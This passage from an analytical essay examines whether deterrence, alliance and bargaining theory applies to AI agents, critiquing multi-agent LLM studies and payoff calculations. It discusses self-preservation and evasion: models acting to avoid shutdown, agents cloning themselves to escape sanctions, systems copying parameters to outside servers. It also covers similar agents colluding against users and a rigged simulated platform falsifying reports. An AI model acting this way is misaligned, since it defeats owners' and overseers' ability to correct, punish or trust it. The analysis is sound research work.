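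Punishment may also have less effect on language models than it had on the Diplomacy agents. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, simulated a town of Grok agents and found that sanctions didn't change the behaviour of the agents that received them. In one of their studies, the median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. However, a single agent committed at least 86 percent of the crimes, and its prompt had encouraged it to offend. The result therefore says little about agents that weigh a punishment against a gain. (The researchers had also designed the system of prevention that they compared with sanctions.)

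An agent's prompt can affect its reliability in other ways. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed how much the prompts of GPT-4o agents in a simulated community emphasised benevolence, which turned cooperation into betrayal. An ally that can't see the prompt has no warning of such a change.

### Groups that models say they would stay in

In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran 2,400 episodes in which six agents sorted themselves into groups to answer questions. Two agents used GPT-4, two Claude 3 Opus and two Llama 3 70B, all models from 2024. In each round, every agent compared its current group with the alternatives, and one agent could move. An episode counted as Nash-stable if, within 30 rounds, every agent preferred to stay in its current group.

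The researchers' own prompting method, Coalition-of-Thought, prompts a model to list the skills in each group, look for complementary strengths, estimate how well each group would perform, consider the overhead of coordination, and then state a preference. Each method in the table had 400 episodes. Consistency is how often a model gave the same answer when asked the same question again.

| Method | Nash-stable | Consistency | Accuracy of answers |
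|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 28.3% | – | 0.58 |
| Joining whichever group has the highest immediate value | 52.1% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Asking for a preference directly | 41.8% | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Majority vote over several chains of reasoning | 62.7% | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Coalition-of-Thought | 73.2% | 0.86 | 0.81 |

The new prompt increased the share of stable episodes by 31.4 percentage points over a direct question and by 14.8 points over ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Stability fell as the number of agents grew, from 82 percent with four agents to 57 percent with ten.

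The paper also offers two mathematical guarantees, but neither is very informative about these models. Under one theorem, a stable grouping exists if, among other conditions, the agents' margin of error is less than half the smallest difference in value between groups. Guo and colleagues put that difference at 0.08, so the margin would have to be below 0.04. They measured margins of 0.14 to 0.22 and acknowledge that the theorem doesn't apply. The true requirement is even stricter, because their formula gives some groups values only 0.005 apart.

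The second theorem gives a minimum probability of stability. It multiplies the chance that agents answer consistently by the chance that consistent agents reach a stable grouping:

0.86⁵ × 0.98¹⁰ × 0.90 ≈ 0.35.

The observed 73.2 percent is well above this minimum. But Guo and colleagues took the factor of 0.90 from the same episodes, so the minimum isn't an independent prediction. Under the theorem's formula, that factor is about 0.38, which lowers the guaranteed minimum to about 15 percent.

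The paper's use of "stable" is a more serious problem. Its formula defines a group's value as the average of its best scores in mathematics, facts and logic, minus a coordination cost of 0.15 × *k*<sup>1.3</sup> for *k* members, who share the value equally. With the paper's skill scores, an agent gets between 0.51 and 0.57 alone and at most 0.19 in a pair. Every agent therefore does best alone, and the only Nash-stable grouping is six groups of one.

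The average group had 2.1 members, so the models didn't settle on that grouping. One GPT-4 agent left its group of one to join two others because its skill in mathematics complemented theirs. The paper presents this as a success, but the agent's payoff under the formula fell from 0.57 to 0.04. The experiment counted groups as stable when their members replied that they would stay, whether or not staying was in their interest.

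The stability measure therefore mainly reflects whether models keep giving the same answer, which explains why it tracks consistency so closely. The prompt may still be useful, because the groups also answered more questions correctly. But the experiment doesn't show that an alliance of these models would survive a better offer from outside. An experimenter could test this by paying each agent according to the formula, letting outsiders bid for members, and counting how many groups stay together.

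### Voting on whether to retaliate

An alliance that retaliates jointly needs a rule for deciding when to do so. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) models the choice of rule for states that share control of a weapon. Each member is more likely to vote for retaliation after a real attack than after a false alarm. Requiring more votes reduces mistaken retaliation but also makes the threat less credible.

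Suppose each of four members votes to retaliate 60 percent of the time after a real attack and 20 percent of the time after a false alarm, independently of the others. A simple majority requires three votes. After a real attack, the chance of getting at least three is

4 × 0.6³ × 0.4 + 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.475.

The chance that all four agree is 0.6⁴, or about 0.13. The same calculation with 20 percent gives the chance of retaliating after a false alarm.

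| Votes required | Retaliation after a real attack | Retaliation after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One | 97.4% | 59.0% |
| Two | 82.1% | 18.1% |
| Three (simple majority) | 47.5% | 2.7% |
| Four (unanimity) | 13.0% | 0.16% |

Aambø assumes that retaliation also wipes out the attacker's gain. With the gain of 10 and loss of 30 used earlier, the chance of retaliation must therefore be at least one quarter to deter the attack, which a simple majority achieves but unanimity doesn't. The alliance would have to threaten a loss of more than 67 to deter the attack under unanimity, but just over 11 would be enough under a simple majority.

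Aambø compares rules by subtracting the chance of retaliating after a false alarm from the chance of retaliating after a real attack, and finds that requiring two votes out of four usually works best. The paper calls this the majority rule, but it defines a majority as more than half, which would be three votes. With the figures above, the difference between the two chances is 64 percentage points when two votes are required and 45 when three are.

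This comparison weights both kinds of error equally and does not account for how often each situation occurs. If there were 100 false alarms for every real attack, an alliance that required two votes would retaliate by mistake about 18 times per real attack. Requiring three votes would reduce that to about 2.7 times, and requiring unanimity would reduce it to about once per six real attacks. An alliance that often misreads harmless events may therefore prefer a stricter rule, even though this makes its threat less credible.

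The voting rule also determines which of Snyder's two risks is greater. If the vote must be unanimous, one member can abandon the rest by voting no. If two votes are enough, two members can draw the other two into a fight they voted against.

Aambø doesn't apply the model to AI systems, but its probabilities would be easier to measure for programs than for governments. An experimenter could show each program a set of recorded attacks and harmless incidents and count how often it votes to retaliate. The assumption that members vote independently would be harder to meet. If all four members ran the same AI model on the same data, they would usually vote alike. Under any of the four rules, the alliance would then retaliate after about 60 percent of real attacks and 20 percent of false alarms, the same rates as a single member.

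## Which assumptions about states fail for AI systems

Theories of deterrence, arms races and alliances assume that the parties decide separately, but four allies that run the same AI model on the same data vote the same way, which four states would hardly ever do. The theories also assume that no authority stands above the parties, that each party lasts and has its own goals, that it can retaliate after an attack, and that it has time to think. States meet these conditions only roughly, and AI systems break some of them altogether, which sometimes makes conflict less likely.

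### Owners, courts and the off switch

Theories of war usually start from anarchy, meaning that no authority above the states can enforce their agreements or protect them. The security dilemma depends on this, as does the commitment problem, in which a growing power can't credibly promise to stay moderate. Most AI systems, by contrast, run on hardware that somebody owns, under some country's laws, and the owner can stop or alter them. If one firm's agent breaks a deal with another's, the second firm can go to court, so a promise can be credible even if the agents have no way to bind themselves.

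Ownership also weakens threats. An agent may threaten to retaliate whatever the consequences, but an owner who would suffer them has good reason to stop it. Deterrence should therefore be weaker between two owned agents than between two states, and also less necessary. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* describes a situation in which anarchy would return, where no AI system has a decisive advantage over the others and nobody can enforce the law over all of them.

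An authority helps only if it is impartial, as Hyland-Wood and colleagues showed in their simulated town of Grok agents. They divided ten agents among three organisations and let one, Org C, run the platform that blocked crimes and judged complaints. While Org C was honest, there were no crimes. The researchers then programmed it to let its own agents' crimes through, delete the evidence and file false reports against the others. Over five runs, one of Org C's agents committed 71 crimes. The platform upheld none of the agents' 42 complaints but all 55 false reports, sanctioning an innocent agent each time. The same cheating failed when every organisation instead checked each action against its own copy of a shared record.

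These totals follow from how the researchers programmed the cheating, so the victims' reactions are more informative. States that nobody protects tend to arm themselves. The agents of the other two organisations instead complained 3 times on the first day and 24 times on the second. They tried to attack Org C's agents 5 times, compared with 6 under the honest platform, and never proposed expelling them. Perhaps these agents aren't inclined to retaliate, but their prompt also told them that the platform refused crimes, which left them little reason to try.

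Law can also deter in cases where mutual danger doesn't. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models a race in which a shared catastrophe deters neither side. In the model, private liability (a loss that falls only on whoever caused the harm) deters both sides once it reaches twice the loss that one competitor would suffer from the catastrophe. A government could impose such liability on companies, but it would be hard to impose on governments.

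### What a threat to an AI system would be aimed at

A state can't normally escape punishment by becoming a different state, but an AI system's owner can copy, retrain or replace it between the offence and the punishment. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an agent under sanctions might also clone itself and get new credentials, much as the owners of a failing firm open a "phoenix company" to avoid its liabilities. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) adds that the law can't hold AI agents responsible for crimes, because they aren't legal persons, and that it is unclear what punishing something without a body would mean.

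Replacement weakens the threat of future punishment in a way that is easy to calculate. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma used earlier, permanent punishment deters if δ, the weight on the next round, is at least 1/2. Let *s* be the chance, each round, that the others can still recognise the offender. Once they can't, it starts again with a clean record. The condition becomes

δ*s* ≥ 1/2.

If a patient agent with a discount factor (δ) of 0.95 can shed its identity half the time, the product of δ and its chance of keeping that identity is only 0.475, so it defects.

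An AI system can also keep its name after the model behind it is replaced. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation differs between generations of models as well as between developers. One version's reputation is therefore weak evidence of how its successor will behave.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that to deter, a punishment has to reach whatever has the goals. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whenever either misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her. If both are happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes, and only punishing both will work.

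If all copies of a model share one goal, deleting a single copy threatens very little, but if each copy cares only about its own task, deletion may be a serious threat even when the developer keeps the model's parameters. Arbel and colleagues mention that Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' parameters, partly because models sometimes act to avoid shutdown. The promise will have the intended effect only if a model's goals belong to its parameters and not to a particular copy or conversation. An experimenter could test this by threatening, in separate runs, to delete one copy, delete every copy, or cancel the task, and comparing which threat changes the agent's behaviour.

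Arbel and colleagues would aim the threat at resources instead, because an agent needs money and computing power whatever its goal is. They propose a new kind of company, the A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and it could act only by presenting a secure digital certificate. The systems running an A-corp would share control only with systems that had the same goals, since any other system might take the assets. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money. Over time, the surviving companies should each have a coherent set of goals and assets they could lose.

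This is a reasonable target for deterrence, but the argument about survival is untested, and an A-corp that is nearly bankrupt has little left to lose. The law could also punish the human owners, which the proposal makes easier by linking every A-corp to identifiable people. Punishing owners works when they could have prevented the harm, but it works less well when an agent makes thousands of decisions that nobody reviews.

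The main offender's prompt may not be the only reason sanctions failed in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' town. By their rough calculation, an act of intimidation earned 80 points of influence, a proven report took 210 from the offender, and agents reported only about a third of crimes. The expected loss was therefore about 69 points even if every report led to a sanction, and about 34 when proof depended on witnesses. The gain exceeded the expected loss in both cases, so a human weighing the two would also have kept offending.

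### When both sides run the same model

The usual argument for defecting in a one-round prisoner's dilemma treats the two choices as independent, but copies of one program with the same input will choose alike. The only possible results are then mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Both players prefer mutual cooperation, so each copy should cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter made a similar argument about perfectly rational people in 1983 and called it superrationality. He reasoned that if logic dictates an answer, every ideal thinker will arrive at it, in a column quoted in *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality On Symmetric Games* (2017).

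Philosophers disagree about this argument. Causal decision theory considers only what a choice causes. One copy's choice doesn't cause the other's, so the theory recommends defecting. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating, because it treats a player's choice as evidence of what its copy will do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) bases a theory of learning agents on evidential reasoning. These agents model themselves as part of the world they predict, so cooperation between copies can be an equilibrium.

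Cooperation between similar programs is possible without settling this dispute. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022) studied players that submit programs and receive a number measuring how different the two programs are. A program can cooperate when the number is low and defect when it is high. If a player switches to a defecting program, the number rises and the other program defects. The ordinary threat of punishment therefore sustains cooperation, provided that somebody measures the difference honestly.

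*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested how nine language models play a prisoner's dilemma when told that the other agent is similar to them. Each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 3 and the other got 0. Without any mention of similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected practically every time. The researchers then told each model that the other agent's decision-making was similar to its own by some percentage. Six models always defected at 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level and tended to reason that it had no control over the other agent. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time at a similarity of 80 percent, but never at the highest levels.

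A short calculation shows why there should be a threshold. Suppose the other agent makes the same choice as the first with probability *b* and otherwise defects. Cooperating then earns 2*b* on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperation is better if *b* is above 1/2. If the other agent instead makes the opposite choice with probability 1 − *b*, defecting earns *b* + 3(1 − *b*) on average, and the threshold rises to 3/4. Both assumptions appear in the models' written reasoning, the first more often.

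Kundu and colleagues also changed the payoffs so that cooperating gave the other player 3 more points. Under the first assumption, cooperating then earns 5*b*, which lowers the threshold to 1/5. Three of the five models in this test shifted as predicted, cooperating almost always once similarity reached somewhere between 10 and 30 percent. Their choices apparently depended on both the similarity and the payoffs, not just on friendly wording.

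Some models, however, cooperated even when the similarity score supposedly came from comparing random coin tosses or dice rolls. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly ignored such scores, and even they cooperated about 25 and 67 percent of the time, respectively, when the score was 100 percent. An opponent could exploit this by inventing a score. The models also overestimated their similarity to others. When the score was their actual rate of agreement on a test of expert knowledge, they nearly always defected and averaged 1.02 points. When they judged similarity themselves after reading each other's answers and reasoning on the same test, they averaged 1.62 points.

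Whether a model cooperates seems to depend less on being told that its opponent is a copy than on expecting the opponent to act as it does. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven models. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy.

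Telling a model that its opponent is the same model has effects that vary with the prompt. In *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), pairs of models decided how many of 10 points to put in a common pot each round. GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4 but was told that its opponent was GPT-4o. This made it contribute 2.3 points less when both players' prompts stressed collective welfare, but 3.0 points more when both stressed personal gain. When the researchers reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the rules and no longer asked for reasoning, the differences shrank to 0.5 points less and 0.1 points more.

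Deterrence theory therefore probably underestimates how peaceful two copies could be, since they may hold back without any threat of retaliation. But the argument applies only when their situations are symmetric. If one copy guards a network and the other has orders to break into it, they face different choices, so the attacker's decision to attack doesn't imply that the defender will do anything similar. Kundu and colleagues also found that similarity was much less effective with more than two players.

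Similarity also creates risks. If two independent systems each misread one in a hundred harmless events as an attack, both will misread the same event only once in 10,000 events. Two copies with the same data will both misread one event in a hundred, and may then retaliate against each other at the same moment. Kundu and colleagues add that similar agents might cooperate against everyone else, for example by colluding against their users.

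### Goals that can be edited or merged

States occasionally unite, but their citizens keep their old aims. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, argued that AI systems could combine their aims as well. He compared them to two companies that want to cooperate. Companies that trade with each other have to bargain, enforce contracts and cope with hidden information. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the new company still has to keep its managers and staff working for the common good. Two AI systems could avoid that problem too by building a third that maximises a weighted average of their goals, and then giving it everything they own. They would only have to inspect the new system while building it, which Dai thought much easier than proving what code an existing system runs.

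A merger would solve the problem of shifting power, because the merged system would face no later bargain. In the earlier example with two prizes of 1, B attacked because it didn't trust A's promises. B could expect 1.7 from the fight, and A could expect 0.1. A merged system could give B's goals anything between 1.7 and 1.9 and A's goals the rest, and both sides would do better than by fighting.

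The two systems would still have to agree on the weights, which brings back the original dispute over division. If A and B each value every hour of computing time equally, a merged system that maximizes a weighted average of their goals gives all the time to the goal with the larger weight, even if the weights are 51 and 49 percent. The split is more moderate if each extra hour is worth less than the last. With ten hours, weights of two thirds and one third, and a value equal to the square root of the hours, the split is eight to two. If extra hours don't lose value in this way, the agreement would have to specify the division itself or include a lottery.

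More basically, trained neural networks have no written list of goals that a merger could average. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* connects mergers with designs whose goals have a compact formal description, and considers these designs less compatible with how developers now build AI. Present systems also can't give away their owners' property. Dai's conclusion that any society of AI systems may voluntarily merge into one is therefore a conjecture about systems unlike today's. He also noted that minds that can change their own goals but can't merge might need a trusted third party to check the changes, and that there is no third party once only two groups remain.

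The number of parties to deter or ally with could also shrink even if no systems merged their goals. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* suggests that copies of one system, all serving the same person, could run much larger parts of the economy than companies do now. The parties that remained would then be more powerful.

For now, editing AI agents' goals matters more than merging agents. An owner can rewrite an agent's goals in an afternoon and change them back just as easily. The owner can therefore remove a dangerous aim such as spite, but any promise that rests on the agent's current goals is less reliable than a similar promise from a state, whose interests usually change slowly.

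### Backups and the ability to strike back

Nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that survive an attack, such as missiles on submarines. Hidden backups might similarly allow an AI system to retaliate after an attack. Arbel and colleagues discuss the danger that a system copies its parameters to outside servers, though they treat this as a way to survive and keep pursuing its goals, not to retaliate.

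With the gain of 10 and harm of 30 used earlier, the threat of retaliation deters an attacker if its probability is above one third. If the attacker can find and destroy any given backup with a probability of 90 percent, a single backup survives one time in ten, which isn't enough. With four independent backups, the chance that at least one survives is

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34,

which is just enough. But copies of a program are rarely independent. If one software flaw, or one order from the owner, has a 70 percent chance of disabling all of them, the chance of survival can't exceed 30 percent, however many there are. A sudden advance can also remove the protection. An attacker that learns to find each backup 99 percent of the time leaves four of them with a 4 percent chance.

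A copy that survives an attack also needs a computer to run on and a way to reach the attacker before it can retaliate. Even then, it may have little to threaten, because the attacker can make backups too. The Cold War superpowers could hide their missiles but not their cities, so they remained vulnerable to retaliation. An AI system that can restore its programs and data loses only some time. Retaliation would have to hit something the attacker can't copy, such as its chips, its money, its network access or a secret that loses its value once published.

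Backups on both sides deter more by denial than by punishment, because they make an attack less useful and retaliation less damaging. They still reduce the advantage of striking first.

### Decisions in seconds

A party that expects to survive an attack can also wait before responding. A system with secure backups could pause for an hour while a person examined an alarm, but one that might lose everything in the first second has to respond at once. The time the parties have therefore depends partly on how well they can protect themselves and partly on how fast they compute.

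Speed increases the number of mistakes even when accuracy is high. A government that misread one event in a million would almost never go to war by accident, because it faces only a few crises a year. A security agent with the same error rate that examines a million events a day would raise one false alarm a day on average. If a person correctly rejected 99 percent of these, three or four a year would still lead to mistaken retaliation. Automatic nuclear systems have made errors while handling far fewer events. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* mentions that unforeseen details such as unusual weather nearly caused mistaken launches.

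SIPRI's essay reports that AI companies already use "circuit breakers", which call in a human when an agent crosses certain thresholds. But these usually monitor a single company's agents, and an exchange between two agents can escalate without either doing anything unusual by its own standards. The human may also provide little real oversight. Arbel and colleagues observe that most software engineers let an agent finish its task however it sees fit and intervene only if they dislike the result.

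Fast decisions also change how the parties signal. Moving troops to a border is slow, visible and expensive, which gives the other side time to notice and back down. A program can prepare an attack invisibly and launch it at once. It can also exchange far more information in a second than diplomats can in a week, but only if its designer gave it a channel and the other side has reason to believe the messages. Without such a channel, false alarms are more likely to lead to retaliation, and a target that expects harm even if it holds back is harder to deter.

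### What doesn't depend on the parties being states

One reply to these objections is that the causes of conflict aren't specific to states. Two agents that need the same chips face scarcity, whoever owns the chips. Each may know something about its own strength that the other doesn't, and both may be unable to guarantee what they will do next month. Fearon's bargaining model assumes little more than these conditions.

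The reply that scarcity gives agents a reason for conflict is convincing for bargaining failure, but less convincing for deterrence by punishment and for alliances. Deterrence by punishment also requires that others can find the offender again and threaten something it can't replace. Alliances require members whose goals won't have changed by the time an ally needs help.

When AI systems act for states, most of the assumptions about states still hold. No court can force either government to keep a promise. A state can still be punished after it deletes the agent that carried out the attack, and it still has submarines and missiles whatever happens to its software. The goals in dispute are the government's own, and the other side can't edit them.

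Agents run by rival governments still act in seconds, and they may use the same model or models with much the same training. In SIPRI's example, one state's agent attacks and another's defends, and the danger comes from automatic escalation combined with the lack of any authority that could stop both sides. The essay recommends testing agents from different companies together in neutral environments before deployment, but notes that no existing framework requires or enables companies to do so. Rival governments would be even more reluctant to take part, because a test of their cyber agents would show the other side how those agents respond to an attack.
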